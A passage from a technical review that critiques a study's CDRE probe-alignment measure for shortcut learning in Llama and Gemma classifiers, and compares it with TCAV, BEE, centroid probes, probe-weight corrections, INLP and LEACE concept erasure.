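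### Penalising alignment

Singh also tried to reduce the harm by penalising alignment during training. The loss became

*L = L_task + 0.1·L_CDRE*

Singh computed the penalty from the last layer's average activations. It discourages correlation between their projections onto the two probe directions. Singh refitted these directions every ten training steps on a balanced set of examples. For comparison, Singh used Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a classifier, finds the training examples the classifier gets wrong, and gives them five times the weight in a second round of training.

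These are the results at a shortcut ratio of 99%, with 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples:

| | Clean accuracy, ordinary | With penalty | With JTT | Gap, ordinary | With penalty | With JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 30.2 | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| Capitalisation, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 37.4 | 27.3 | 36.1 |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 14.0 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
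| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 11.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% | 15.0 | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 13.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |

The penalty lowered the final CDRE for capitalisation from 0.28 to 0.07 in Llama and from 0.23 to 0.05 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix, CDRE was below 0.01 before any penalty, and the penalty did not improve clean accuracy. Singh therefore recommends using CDRE to decide when mitigation is worth the effort.

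### Was the speaker prefix harmless?

The speaker-prefix gaps in these runs, 14.0 and 11.5 points, are nearly as large as the word-overlap gaps of 15.0 and 13.0 points. Singh counts the overlap gaps as evidence of harmful reliance, so the prefix can't serve as an example of a harmless shortcut.

The ratio sweep contradicts Singh's reading more directly. Llama's CDRE was in about the same range for the prefix and for word overlap, but its gap was 30 points for the prefix and 15 for overlap. CDRE for the prefix was very low only in the mitigation runs. It was about ten times higher in the sweep, and Singh does not explain the difference.

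CDRE also fails to rank the two models by gap. In the sweep, Gemma had the higher CDRE for capitalisation but the smaller gap. In the mitigation runs, Llama had the higher CDRE but the smaller gap.

The JTT results also conflict with the practical recommendation. JTT narrowed the prefix gap by 2.1 points in Llama and 2.4 in Gemma, although CDRE was near zero. On capitalisation, where CDRE was highest, JTT widened Llama's gap. Singh explains that Llama made only 7 errors on its 10,000 training examples in the first round, so JTT had few examples to upweight. Whether mitigation helps therefore depends on the method as well as on alignment.

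### Lower-case text and the "clean" test

SST-2 is already in lower case. *UniCase* (2020), a paper on how language models handle capital letters, identifies SST-2 as the only lower-cased task in GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In one copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, the first hundred training examples are all in lower case, including names such as "karen black" and "robert duvall".

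The capitalisation rule therefore leaves positive sentences unchanged, so every sentence in the clean test carries the cue for "positive", and the negative ones are all conflicting examples. A classifier that judged only by letter case would label every sentence positive and be right about half the time, which is close to Llama's 49.0%.

The clean test for the speaker prefix has no prefixes, so none of its sentences conflict with the shortcut. This also affects training, because the 1% of training examples that don't follow the shortcut have no prefixes either.

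| Shortcut | The other 1% of training examples | The clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Lower case, so the negative ones conflict | Lower case, so the negative ones conflict |
| Speaker prefix | No prefix, so none conflict | No prefix, so none conflict |
| Word overlap | All conflict | Half conflict |

In the linear model, the size of the gap depends heavily on the test set. With a core signal of strength 2, a shortcut of strength 3 and a head at 45 degrees, accuracy is almost 100% when the shortcut agrees with the label, 92% when it is absent and 24% when it conflicts. The same classifier therefore has a gap of 8 points on a test without the shortcut and 38 points on a test where the shortcut conflicts with the label in half the examples.

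The prefix gaps may therefore understate the classifiers' reliance on the prefix. A classifier could follow the prefix whenever there is one and use the words of the review only when there isn't. It could have a small gap on Singh's test but get every sentence with a swapped prefix wrong. Training would not discourage this, because no training example has the wrong prefix. Putting "Speaker 2:" in front of positive sentences would have tested for this.

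Singh does not say which copy of SST-2 the experiments used, and the original Stanford treebank keeps its capitals. But even with capitals, an ordinary sentence is mostly lower case, so it resembles the positive cue much more than the negative one.

The lower-case text may also have affected CDRE. Singh describes the SST-2 probe set as balanced, with a "50/50 shortcut mix", but does not say how shortcuts were combined with labels. If Singh applied the training rule to half the sentences with each label, only negative sentences would be in capitals, and the correlation between capitals and negative labels would be 0.58. The two probes could then overlap even if the classifier ignored capitals.

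The result for the prefix would depend on what the probe was trained to predict. If the probe was trained to predict whether a sentence had any prefix, its labels would be independent of sentiment, so CDRE would tend to be low even for a classifier that always followed the prefix.

The overlap sweep has a different problem, because its neutral ratio is 50%, while the neutral ratio for the two planted shortcuts is 0%. At 0%, every MNLI training pair conflicts with the overlap shortcut, so overlap predicts the opposite label perfectly. Llama's gap at that ratio was −17.1 points. Singh attributes this to the balanced test being easier, but a model that had learned to reverse the shortcut would produce the same result.

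### How reliable are the mitigation results?

All four large gains in clean accuracy are exactly 10.0 points, and both changes for the speaker prefix are exactly −0.2 points. On 2,000 test examples, a measured gain of 10 points has a standard error of at least 0.67 points. Even if the penalty had the same true effect in all four cases, independent measurements would agree to the nearest tenth of a point about once in 10,000 tries. Singh does not discuss this coincidence, which an error in the code or reporting could explain. The gains need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

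The evidence from repeated runs is also unclear. Singh reports training with random seed 42 throughout. An appendix adds curves for three more seeds, which Singh describes as additional runs in the captions but as "illustrative seed-variation envelopes" in the plot titles. The curves can't be counted as replications unless Singh confirms that they are measurements.

If the gains are real, they could come from extra data rather than lower alignment. The penalty uses a balanced set of examples labeled for both the task and the shortcut, which ordinary training and JTT did not use. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 18 points just by fitting a new head on balanced data. Singh did not compare the penalty with that method, so it is not clear how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

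The penalty also differs from CDRE, since it concerns the correlation between projections and not the angle between directions. In the linear model, let the core and shortcut directions be perpendicular, with strengths 2 and 3. CDRE is then 0. But if the shortcut always agrees with the label, the two projections have a correlation of

*2 × 3 / √((2² + 1)(3² + 1)) = 0.85*

If Singh computed the penalty on the skewed training batches, the penalty would have been large even for perpendicular directions, and the network could have reduced it by weakening either signal. In that case, having no alignment left to remove wouldn't fully explain the lack of improvement for the speaker prefix.

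### What the experiment supports

Capitalisation had the highest CDRE and the largest gap in both models, as the alignment hypothesis predicts. However, the comparison covers only three shortcuts, and capitalisation accounts for most of the relationship. CDRE did not predict which of the other two shortcuts would have the larger gap.

Singh also shows that CDRE differs between shortcuts, but does not show that it increases with the shortcut ratio, because the published curves cover only a ratio of 99%. The curves start at 10% of training, when Llama's CDRE for capitalisation was already close to its maximum, and there is no value from before fine-tuning.

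The results support the narrower claim that decodability alone can't determine the size of the gap. Singh reports that the prefix was almost perfectly decodable in runs whose gaps ranged from 11.5 to 30 points, which agrees with the evidence from replacing heads. The results don't show that CDRE is a better predictor than decodability, because Singh doesn't report probe accuracy for the other shortcuts or compare the two measures across all the runs.

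### Sensitivity of the output to a concept

CDRE compares two probes, and neither is the classifier's head. In the linear model with perpendicular core and shortcut directions, probes fitted on balanced data have a cosine of 0 whatever the angle of the head, although that angle largely determines the harm. (Cosines between probe weights can also mislead because of how the probes are fitted.)

An older method uses the classifier's own output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how a class score changes when the representation moves slightly towards a concept. To find the direction for "striped", for example, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the representations of striped images from those of random images. Its normalised weight vector *v* is the concept direction. For an input with representation *h*, the sensitivity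 of the score for class *k* is

*S = ∇score_k(h)·v*

For a linear head, the sensitivity *S* is the dot product of the head's weight vector and the concept direction. At earlier layers, the gradient varies between inputs, so *S* does too. Kim and colleagues therefore reported the TCAV score, the share of a class's inputs for which *S* is positive. They refitted each concept direction with different random images, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5.

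The TCAV score counts only the signs of *S*, so it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. In the linear model, *S* equals *sin t* for every input, so the score is 1 for any head tilted towards the shortcut. With the strong shortcut, a head at 1 degree classifies 97.4% of conflicting examples correctly and a head at 45 degrees only 24.0%, but both score 1. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could use the size of *S* instead.

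In 2017, Kim et al. checked the TCAV score against a planted shortcut. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that named the class, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture itself stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

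This is useful evidence that the score reflects what a network relies on, though it comes from four networks and the paper describes results for only two classes. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun et al., 2026) cites evidence that methods based on linear classifiers of activations are brittle in practice, and attributes this to their ignoring what the rest of the network does with the activations. That criticism applies more to the concept direction itself than to the TCAV score, which includes the network's gradient.

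### Drift in the head's weights

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) look for shortcuts in the weights of a linear classification head. Their method, BEE, uses a pretrained network such as CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space. It initializes each class's weight vector to the embedding of the class's name, then trains the head on image embeddings. If firemen often appear with fire trucks in the training images, the weight vector for "fire truck" moves towards the embedding of "firemen".

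BEE collects candidate concepts from automatically written captions of the training images and removes those related to any class. For each class *k* and remaining concept *c* with embedding *m(c)*, it computes

*score = w_k·m(c) − min_j w_j·m(c)*

A concept scores high if it supports class *k* much more than it supports some other class. The method keeps the highest-scoring concepts, up to the point where the ranked scores level off. It needs no conflicting examples, although the classifier must share a space with text.

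To find out whether such concepts cause errors, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of several scenes and checked them by hand. These are the results for a CLIP classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Animal in the image | Added concept | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Predicted as the associated class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
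| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

None of the images showed the associated class. The errors for peafowl are strong evidence of a shortcut, because nearly all of them were in favor of the class that BEE had predicted. In the other two scenes, many errors were in favor of different classes, so some of them may simply come from adding objects to the picture.

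The size of the effect varied. Accuracy was 50% on 20 peafowl-and-firefighter images from a different generator, compared with 5.3% on the original images. Other ImageNet classifiers also differed on the original images, with 30.1% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 81.5% for Swin-B, a transformer network. In medical notes, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every note lowered the detection rate for abnormal cases by only 2.2 percentage points.

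BEE's scores therefore identify some concepts that cause serious errors, but the paper does not report how the error rate changes with the score. The method also compares the head with the embedding of a word or phrase, which may differ in direction from the change in an image's representation when firemen are added to the image.

Păduraru and colleagues also changed the alignment directly. They removed all conflicting examples from three training sets and added a penalty that made every class's weight vector equally similar to each concept found by BEE. With two classes, this pushes the difference between their weight vectors to be perpendicular to the concept, as the harmless head is in the linear model. As a control, they applied the same penalty with randomly chosen concepts unrelated to the classes.

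| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Penalty with random concepts | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty with BEE's concepts | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled as offensive or not. The penalty with BEE's concepts helped much more than the control on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but made almost no difference on CelebA. The first two results support the idea that alignment between the head and a shortcut contributes to failure. They are better evidence than Singh's penalty provides, because the control separates the choice of concepts from the general effect of regularisation, and the method used no conflicting examples. Even on Waterbirds, the result is far below the 92.9% that last-layer retraining reached in 2022.

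### Decoding the network's local behaviour

Walker and colleagues replace the activations with a description of what the network does to them. Many networks are piecewise linear, so in a small region around any input, the later layers act as a single linear map. The centroid of an input is the sum of the gradients of that map's outputs:

*centroid = Jᵀ·1*

Here *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the layer's input, and *1* is a vector of ones. Inputs that the network processes the same way have the same centroid, even if their activations differ.

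To compare centroids with activations, Walker and colleagues coloured FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ten colours. They varied how strongly colour was correlated with the type of clothing and trained five networks at each level. A linear probe could recover colour from the activations even when colour was random and so useless for the task. The probe could recover colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was correlated with the label.

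(Walker and colleagues call a feature "spurious" if the network represents it but does not use it. In the terminology used here, such a feature is decodable but not relied on.)

This result shows how a feature can be decodable without affecting the network's later computations. But the experiment varied the correlation in the training data and did not report how much accuracy fell when the colours changed. A centroid probe might therefore track how useful a feature was during training without predicting the size of the robustness gap.

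Centroids can also miss reliance on a shortcut. If only a linear head follows the layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so all the centroids are identical and no probe can recover anything from them, even if the head relies heavily on the shortcut. Adding up the gradients can hide reliance too, because a shortcut that raises one class's score and lowers another's by the same amount cancels out of the sum. Centroids reveal features that change how the network processes an input, but they may not reveal a shortcut that only adds to the score, as the background nearly does on Waterbirds.

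## Can probe directions be trusted to measure alignment?

Singh's CDRE measures alignment by the cosine between the weights of a task probe and a shortcut probe. That works only if each probe's weights point in the direction its feature moves the representation, and they generally don't. The weights also depend on the noise in the representation, other attributes that vary with the feature in the probe's training data, and the amount of that data. Multiplying the classifier's own head by the average change that the shortcut makes in the representation avoids some of these errors, but not all.

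### Weights and mean differences

A good linear probe has to respond to its feature and also cancel noise. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor gets as large a weight as the other, although it records none of the brain signal.

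For two classes with Gaussian noise, let *S* be the covariance matrix of the noise and *d* the difference between the class means. The best linear classifier has the weights

*w = S⁻¹·d*

If the noise is the same in every direction, as in the linear model used so far, these weights point along *d*. Otherwise they can point in a quite different direction. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ by (3, 0), so the second measurement alone contains no information about the class. But the noise in the two measurements is correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone. The large second weight therefore helps prediction but does not indicate where the class signal lies.

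The same effect can hide a harmful shortcut. Take a representation with two coordinates whose noise is uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Changing the label moves the representation by (1, 4), and adding the shortcut moves it by (1, −4). Suppose that a researcher fits the task probe on inputs with the same shortcut value and the shortcut probe on inputs with the same label. Dividing each coordinate of the mean difference by its noise variance gives the weights:

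- task probe: (1/1, 4/4) = (1, 1)
- shortcut probe: (1/1, −4/4) = (1, −1)

The cosine between them is 0, which suggests a harmless shortcut. But if the classifier's head has the same weights as the task probe, adding the shortcut changes its score by

*(1, 1)·(1, −4) = −3*

Changing the label changes the score by 5, so the shortcut has 60% as much influence as the label. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the head is right 96.3% of the time when the shortcut pushes the score towards the correct label and 67.3% of the time when it pushes the other way.

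In a balanced probe set, both attributes vary, so each adds to the noise that the other's probe must cancel. The formula then gives weights proportional to (2, 1) for the task and (2, −1) for the shortcut, with a cosine of 0.6. The score of a head with weights (2, 1) changes by −2 when the shortcut changes and by 6 when the label changes. The cosine has risen from 0 to 0.6, even though the shortcut's relative influence has fallen from 60% to 33%.

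Comparing the two mean differences doesn't solve the problem either. A label difference of (1, 2) is perpendicular to a shortcut difference of (2, −1). But with the same noise, the best task weights are (1, 0.5), so the shortcut changes the score by 1.5, compared with 2 for the label.

The useful quantity combines one vector of each kind:

*reliance = w_head · d_shortcut*

The right vector for the task is the head's weights, because the classifier uses them to compute its score. The right vector for the shortcut is the change in the representation when the shortcut is added, which a researcher can estimate by subtracting the mean representation without the shortcut from the mean with it. The dot product of the two vectors is in the same units as the score, so it can be compared with the effect of changing the label. In the linear model, it equals 2*b sin t*, the reliance calculated earlier.

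Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the movement from a probe's weights. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data gives a vector proportional to the covariance between each activation and the probe's score. In the example with a cosine of 0, this recovers the direction (1, −4) from the shortcut weights (1, −1).

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same correction for concept vectors in image networks. It reports that classifier weights predict a concept's presence accurately but estimate its direction poorly, and that vectors based on the movement give better estimates of a network's sensitivity to concepts. This affects the TCAV score, since Kim and colleagues took their concept directions from classifier weights. However, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a surprisingly high average cosine between the two kinds of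 vector in a ResNet-50, so the difference isn't always large.

### Attributes that correlate with the probe's target

A mean difference can be as misleading as a probe's weights if the shortcut and label are correlated in the data used to estimate it. If the linear model has core strength 2 and shortcut strength 3, and the shortcut and label agree in 95% of examples, the mean difference for the shortcut is 6*v* + 3.6*u* instead of 6*v*. The extra term appears because most examples with different shortcut values also have different labels. A head along *u* ignores the shortcut, but its dot product with this vector is 3.6, almost as large as the 4 for changing the label. Calculating the shortcut difference separately within each label, then averaging, removes the error.

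Probes have the same problem. Applying the formula for the best weights to these data gives task and shortcut probes with a cosine of 0.71, although *u* and *v* are perpendicular. High accuracy would not rule this out, because a probe can separate its target perfectly and still respond to a nuisance attribute, as Klein's pair of scores *T* and *T + αN* showed.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022 that probes trained on correlated data can rely on the wrong attribute. Klein measured how much this reliance varies among equally accurate probes, using four combinations of target and nuisance attributes. The probes' inputs were activations from frozen Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B models, averaged over each text's tokens. At each of seven depths, Klein fitted ten ordinary probes, including a difference of class means and logistic regressions with different amounts of regularisation. Klein trained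 each probe on 2,000 texts in which the nuisance attribute matched the target 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

To measure sensitivity, Klein used edits meant to change only the nuisance, and kept those that two language models both accepted. Changing "Received this book promptly" to "I received this book promptly", for example, adds the first person but leaves the opinion alone. Sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net response to the nuisance, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely moved the scores.

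The table gives the range of sensitivities after training on texts with 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies (BiasBios) | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
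| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For the most sensitive of these CEBaB probes, rewriting only the comments about the food moves the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Accuracy is no guide to which probe to choose. Both extremes of the rank correlation given earlier come from Gemma, where more accurate probes responded less to the nuisance for CEBaB (−0.61) but more for biographies (+0.38).

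The probe's own training data caused most of the sensitivity. In ordinary Amazon reviews, the first person is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. But probes trained with 90% agreement responded more to the first person (a median of 0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). The most accurate probes trained without a correlation had a net sensitivity within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of Amazon review.

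Balanced training was less effective for the restaurant reviews, where sensitivity still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 with Qwen. The models' directions for service and food overlapped, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. That overlap approximately predicted how strongly a service probe made from the difference of class means would respond to food. Logistic probes responded much less to food because their weights can cancel part of the overlap. Contrary to the usual advice about mean differences, a probe that uses them as weights can be worse at ignoring another feature, even though they are better for estimating how a feature moves the representation.

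Klein also tested a way to choose better probes without edited texts. A researcher can choose the probe with the highest AUC on conflicting examples, where the nuisance points to the wrong target class, instead of the one with the highest overall AUC. With Qwen, this lowered average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 for biographies. When the candidates included probes fitted after removing the nuisance's average directions from the activations, sensitivity fell to 0.34 and 0.03. Average AUC fell by at most 0.012 in the first comparison and 0.007 in the second.

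A sensitivity of 0.34 is substantial, so even the best probe in this comparison may not be good enough to measure alignment. The exact figures for restaurant reviews are also uncertain because the judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits. The near-best Qwen probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on those edits, but from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210. Two other language models also rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing the meaning or breaking the text. However, the ranking of probes hardly depended on which edits Klein included.

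### Concept vectors trained without the concept

Klein created the correlations by choosing the training texts, but ordinary photographs already contain many. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can perform using only correlated features. They fitted probes on a pretrained ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, training each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

For horses, for example, they first fitted an ordinary probe and collected 50 images without a horse that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then fitted a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without a horse, so none of its training images contained a horse. Across the 148 objects, these deliberately misaligned probes averaged 74% accuracy on real examples of the object, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

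The weights of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine of 0.62. Probes for related objects were less similar, with a cosine of 0.44 for sinks and toilets. Visualisations suggest what the probes had in common. The ordinary car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

The experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a vector represents the named object. The cosine between two such vectors, one for "water" and one for "waterbird", could reflect the lakes and shorelines in both sets of training images. But these figures don't mean that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from the background. The false positives are the images that the ordinary probe scored as most horse-like, so the procedure guarantees some similarity between the two probes. The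 new probe could also learn about legs and fur, which horses share, from a cow or a dog among the false positives.

### Chance and sample size

Random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that a random unit vector spreads its squared length over *d* coordinates, and its cosine with any fixed direction behaves like one of those coordinates. For 768 dimensions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.036 and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations, about 0.108, as significant.

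The standard deviation would be about 0.022 for Singh's Llama model (2,048 dimensions) and 0.029 for Gemma (1,152 dimensions). In Singh's mitigation runs, the CDRE for the speaker prefix was 0.007 and 0.009, less than random directions would typically give. In the ratio sweep, it was 0.08 to 0.15, or roughly three to seven standard deviations. By this standard, Singh's negative control was clearly aligned with the task in the sweep.

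But the standard is too easy to exceed if activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that language models tend to place inputs in a narrow part of the representation space, so even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. It therefore calculates a baseline from 10,000 random pairs of inputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses random subspaces of a roughly 4,000-dimensional space, which are about 88.7 degrees apart, but this baseline doesn't account for how the activations vary.

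Probe weights can inherit uneven variation in the representations. In an invented example, ten directions share 90% of the variance equally in a 2,048-dimensional representation. If a researcher fits two heavily regularised probes to independent random labels, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with 0.022 if the variance were spread evenly across all dimensions. A standard deviation of 0.28 is as large as Llama's CDRE for capitalisation, which is 0.26 to 0.28. Singh's representations may vary more evenly. A researcher could test whether the real cosine exceeds chance by shuffling the shortcut labels many times, refitting the probe each time and comparing the real cosine with those from the shuffled labels. Singh does not report this baseline.

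Small samples can also make strong alignment look weak. Singh fitted the probes on part of the 100 SST-2 examples and 500 MNLI examples, and tested them on the rest. In the linear model with 2,048 dimensions, suppose the label difference has length 4, the shortcut difference has length 6, and their true cosine is 0.8. Random error in estimating both differences from balanced examples lowers the expected cosine to about 0.18 with 100 examples, 0.47 with 500 and 0.75 with 5,000. The same alignment would therefore look much weaker on SST-2 than on MNLI just because the SST-2 probes had fewer examples.

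The product of the head and the shortcut difference doesn't shrink in this way. The head's weights contain no estimation error, and error in the shortcut difference affects the product only along the head's direction. For a head of length 1, the standard error with 100 balanced examples is 0.2, however many dimensions the representation has. For a head at 45 degrees to a perpendicular shortcut of strength 3, the true product is 4.2, so 100 examples would be enough to detect it.

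Probe weights can also depend on the optimiser. In the experiments by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the representation had many more dimensions than there were training images, and logistic regression separated every training set perfectly. Many weight vectors then fit the data equally well. Stochastic gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, but Adam, another common optimiser, can end up with a substantially different one. Perfect accuracy on the probe's training examples is therefore no evidence that its direction is right.

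### Layers, tokens and nonlinear features

In layers before the last representation, the task direction can differ between inputs, and the shortcut's direction can change with depth. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted a vector for "dog" and moved the activations along it. At the layer they chose, this raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time. At several late layers, it had no clear effect, which they attribute to a poor concept vector, not to a lack of information about dogs.

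The measured sensitivities also depend on which tokens the probes use. Klein's main results average the activations over each text. For biographies with Qwen, the near-best probes had sensitivities of 0.09 to 0.42 with these averages and 0.10 to 0.74 with only the last token. If the head reads only the last token, a direction in the average activations may be only weakly related to its output.

All these methods look for a feature that moves the representation in roughly the same direction each time. A network may instead encode the feature nonlinearly, and Singh acknowledges that linear probes would miss some of that structure. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this failure easy to notice, because the linear probe's accuracy will be poor. But the shortcut can still be harmful when the probe's accuracy is poor, because later layers can use a feature that an earlier layer encodes nonlinearly.

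Even a linear head can be affected by a feature that no linear probe detects. Suppose that a background halves the strength of the core signal, from 2 to 1, without changing the noise. The background moves positive examples by −1 along *u* and negative examples by +1, so the movements average to zero when the labels are balanced. A linear probe for the background can do no better than guess, but the accuracy of a head along *u* falls from 97.7% to 84.1%. The shorter vectors that *SpurAudio* found for sounds with a background could have a similar effect. Reporting the average movement separately for each label would reveal the problem, because the two averages would have opposite signs.

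### When a measured alignment deserves belief

A credible measurement combines the classifier's own head, or its gradient at an earlier layer, with the activations the classifier uses at that point. The shortcut difference should come from examples matched on the label and on any other attribute likely to vary with the shortcut. Comparing edited versions of the same input is better still, provided the edits change only the shortcut. The measured alignment should also be larger than it is with shuffled shortcut labels and stay similar on new examples.

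None of the alignment measures described so far meets all these conditions, because CDRE leaves out the head and BEE leaves out the shortcut's actual movement.

Even an accurate measurement would have to be compared with the classifier's margins (how far its scores are from the threshold), because a large shift does little harm when the core signal is strong. The average shift can also hide a small group of inputs that the shortcut affects strongly.

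With a linear head, the change in score between an input and its edited copy is exactly the dot product of the head's weights and the change in representation. Researchers with such pairs can therefore measure reliance on the shortcut by comparing the classifier's scores, without estimating a direction. Directions are more useful when the shortcut is easy to label but hard to edit, such as a patient's age in an X-ray.

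## What do interventions on the representation show?

When a shortcut is hard to edit in the input, a researcher can try to edit it in the representation instead. The classifier processes the input up to some layer, the researcher removes or changes the shortcut there, and the remaining layers compute an output from the edited vector. If the output changes, the classifier seems to rely on the shortcut. Unlike a probe, this test uses the classifier's own output, but its reliability depends on how well the edit changes the shortcut without changing anything else.

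In the linear model, the ideal edit removes the component of the representation along the shortcut direction *v*:

*h′ = h − (v·h)·v*

Suppose the core signal has strength 2 and the shortcut has strength 3. A head along the core direction *u* gives the same scores before and after this edit, so the test correctly shows no reliance. For a head at 45 degrees, accuracy on conflicting examples rises from 24.0% to 97.7%, because the edit removes both the shortcut's signal and the noise along *v*. Accuracy on agreeing examples falls from over 99.9% to 97.7%. A researcher without conflicting examples would see only this small fall, which shows that the head relies on the shortcut but not that this reliance lowers accuracy on conflicting examples.

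### Iterative null-space projection

In practice, researchers have to estimate the direction to remove. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed doing this with a series of probes, a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear probe for the attribute.
2. Project every representation onto the probe's null space, which is the set of vectors that the probe's weights map to zero. This probe can no longer tell the representations apart.
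3. Fit a new probe to the projected representations and project again.
4. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors that a linear probe could sort into male-associated and female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, a linear probe was 49.3% accurate, but a small neural network still recovered the distinction with 85.0% accuracy. INLP therefore removes only what a linear probe can find. Several nonlinear layers after the edit may still use the attribute, so an unchanged output does not prove that the classifier ignores it.

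INLP often needs many rounds because a probe's weights may not point in the direction that the attribute moves the representation. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the noise has variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, the shortcut moves the representation by (1, −4), and the label moves it by (1, 4). The best shortcut probe has weights (1, −1). Projecting onto its null space changes the shortcut's movement to (−1.5, −1.5), which a new probe can still detect. The label's movement becomes (2.5, 2.5), which lies along the same line, so the second round removes both the shortcut and the label.

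*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the class means hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

### Linear erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) proves that an attribute is linearly erased, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, replacing every representation with the average for its attribute value can't increase a linear classifier's average loss. If those averages are equal, the classifier gets the same vector every time after the replacement and can only make a constant guess.

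Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, then projects out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and finally undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

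*r(h) = h − (q·(h − m))·d, where q = C⁻¹d / (d·C⁻¹d)*

Here *m* is the average representation, *C* is the covariance matrix of the representations, and *d* is the difference between the two class means. The vector *q* points in the same direction as the best probe's weights, so it determines how much to subtract from each input. The subtraction is along *d*, the direction in which the attribute moves the representation.

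In the two-coordinate example, *q* is (0.2, −0.2). In one step, LEACE reduces the shortcut's movement from (1, −4) to zero and leaves the label with a movement of (1.6, 1.6). INLP could remove the shortcut's movement only by destroying the label's signal as well.

A representation can still depend on the group when the group averages are equal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can then still rank one group above another, as measured by AUC. In the earlier example, LEACE would also miss the harmful background that halves the core signal, because that background does not change the average representation.

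### Amnesic probing

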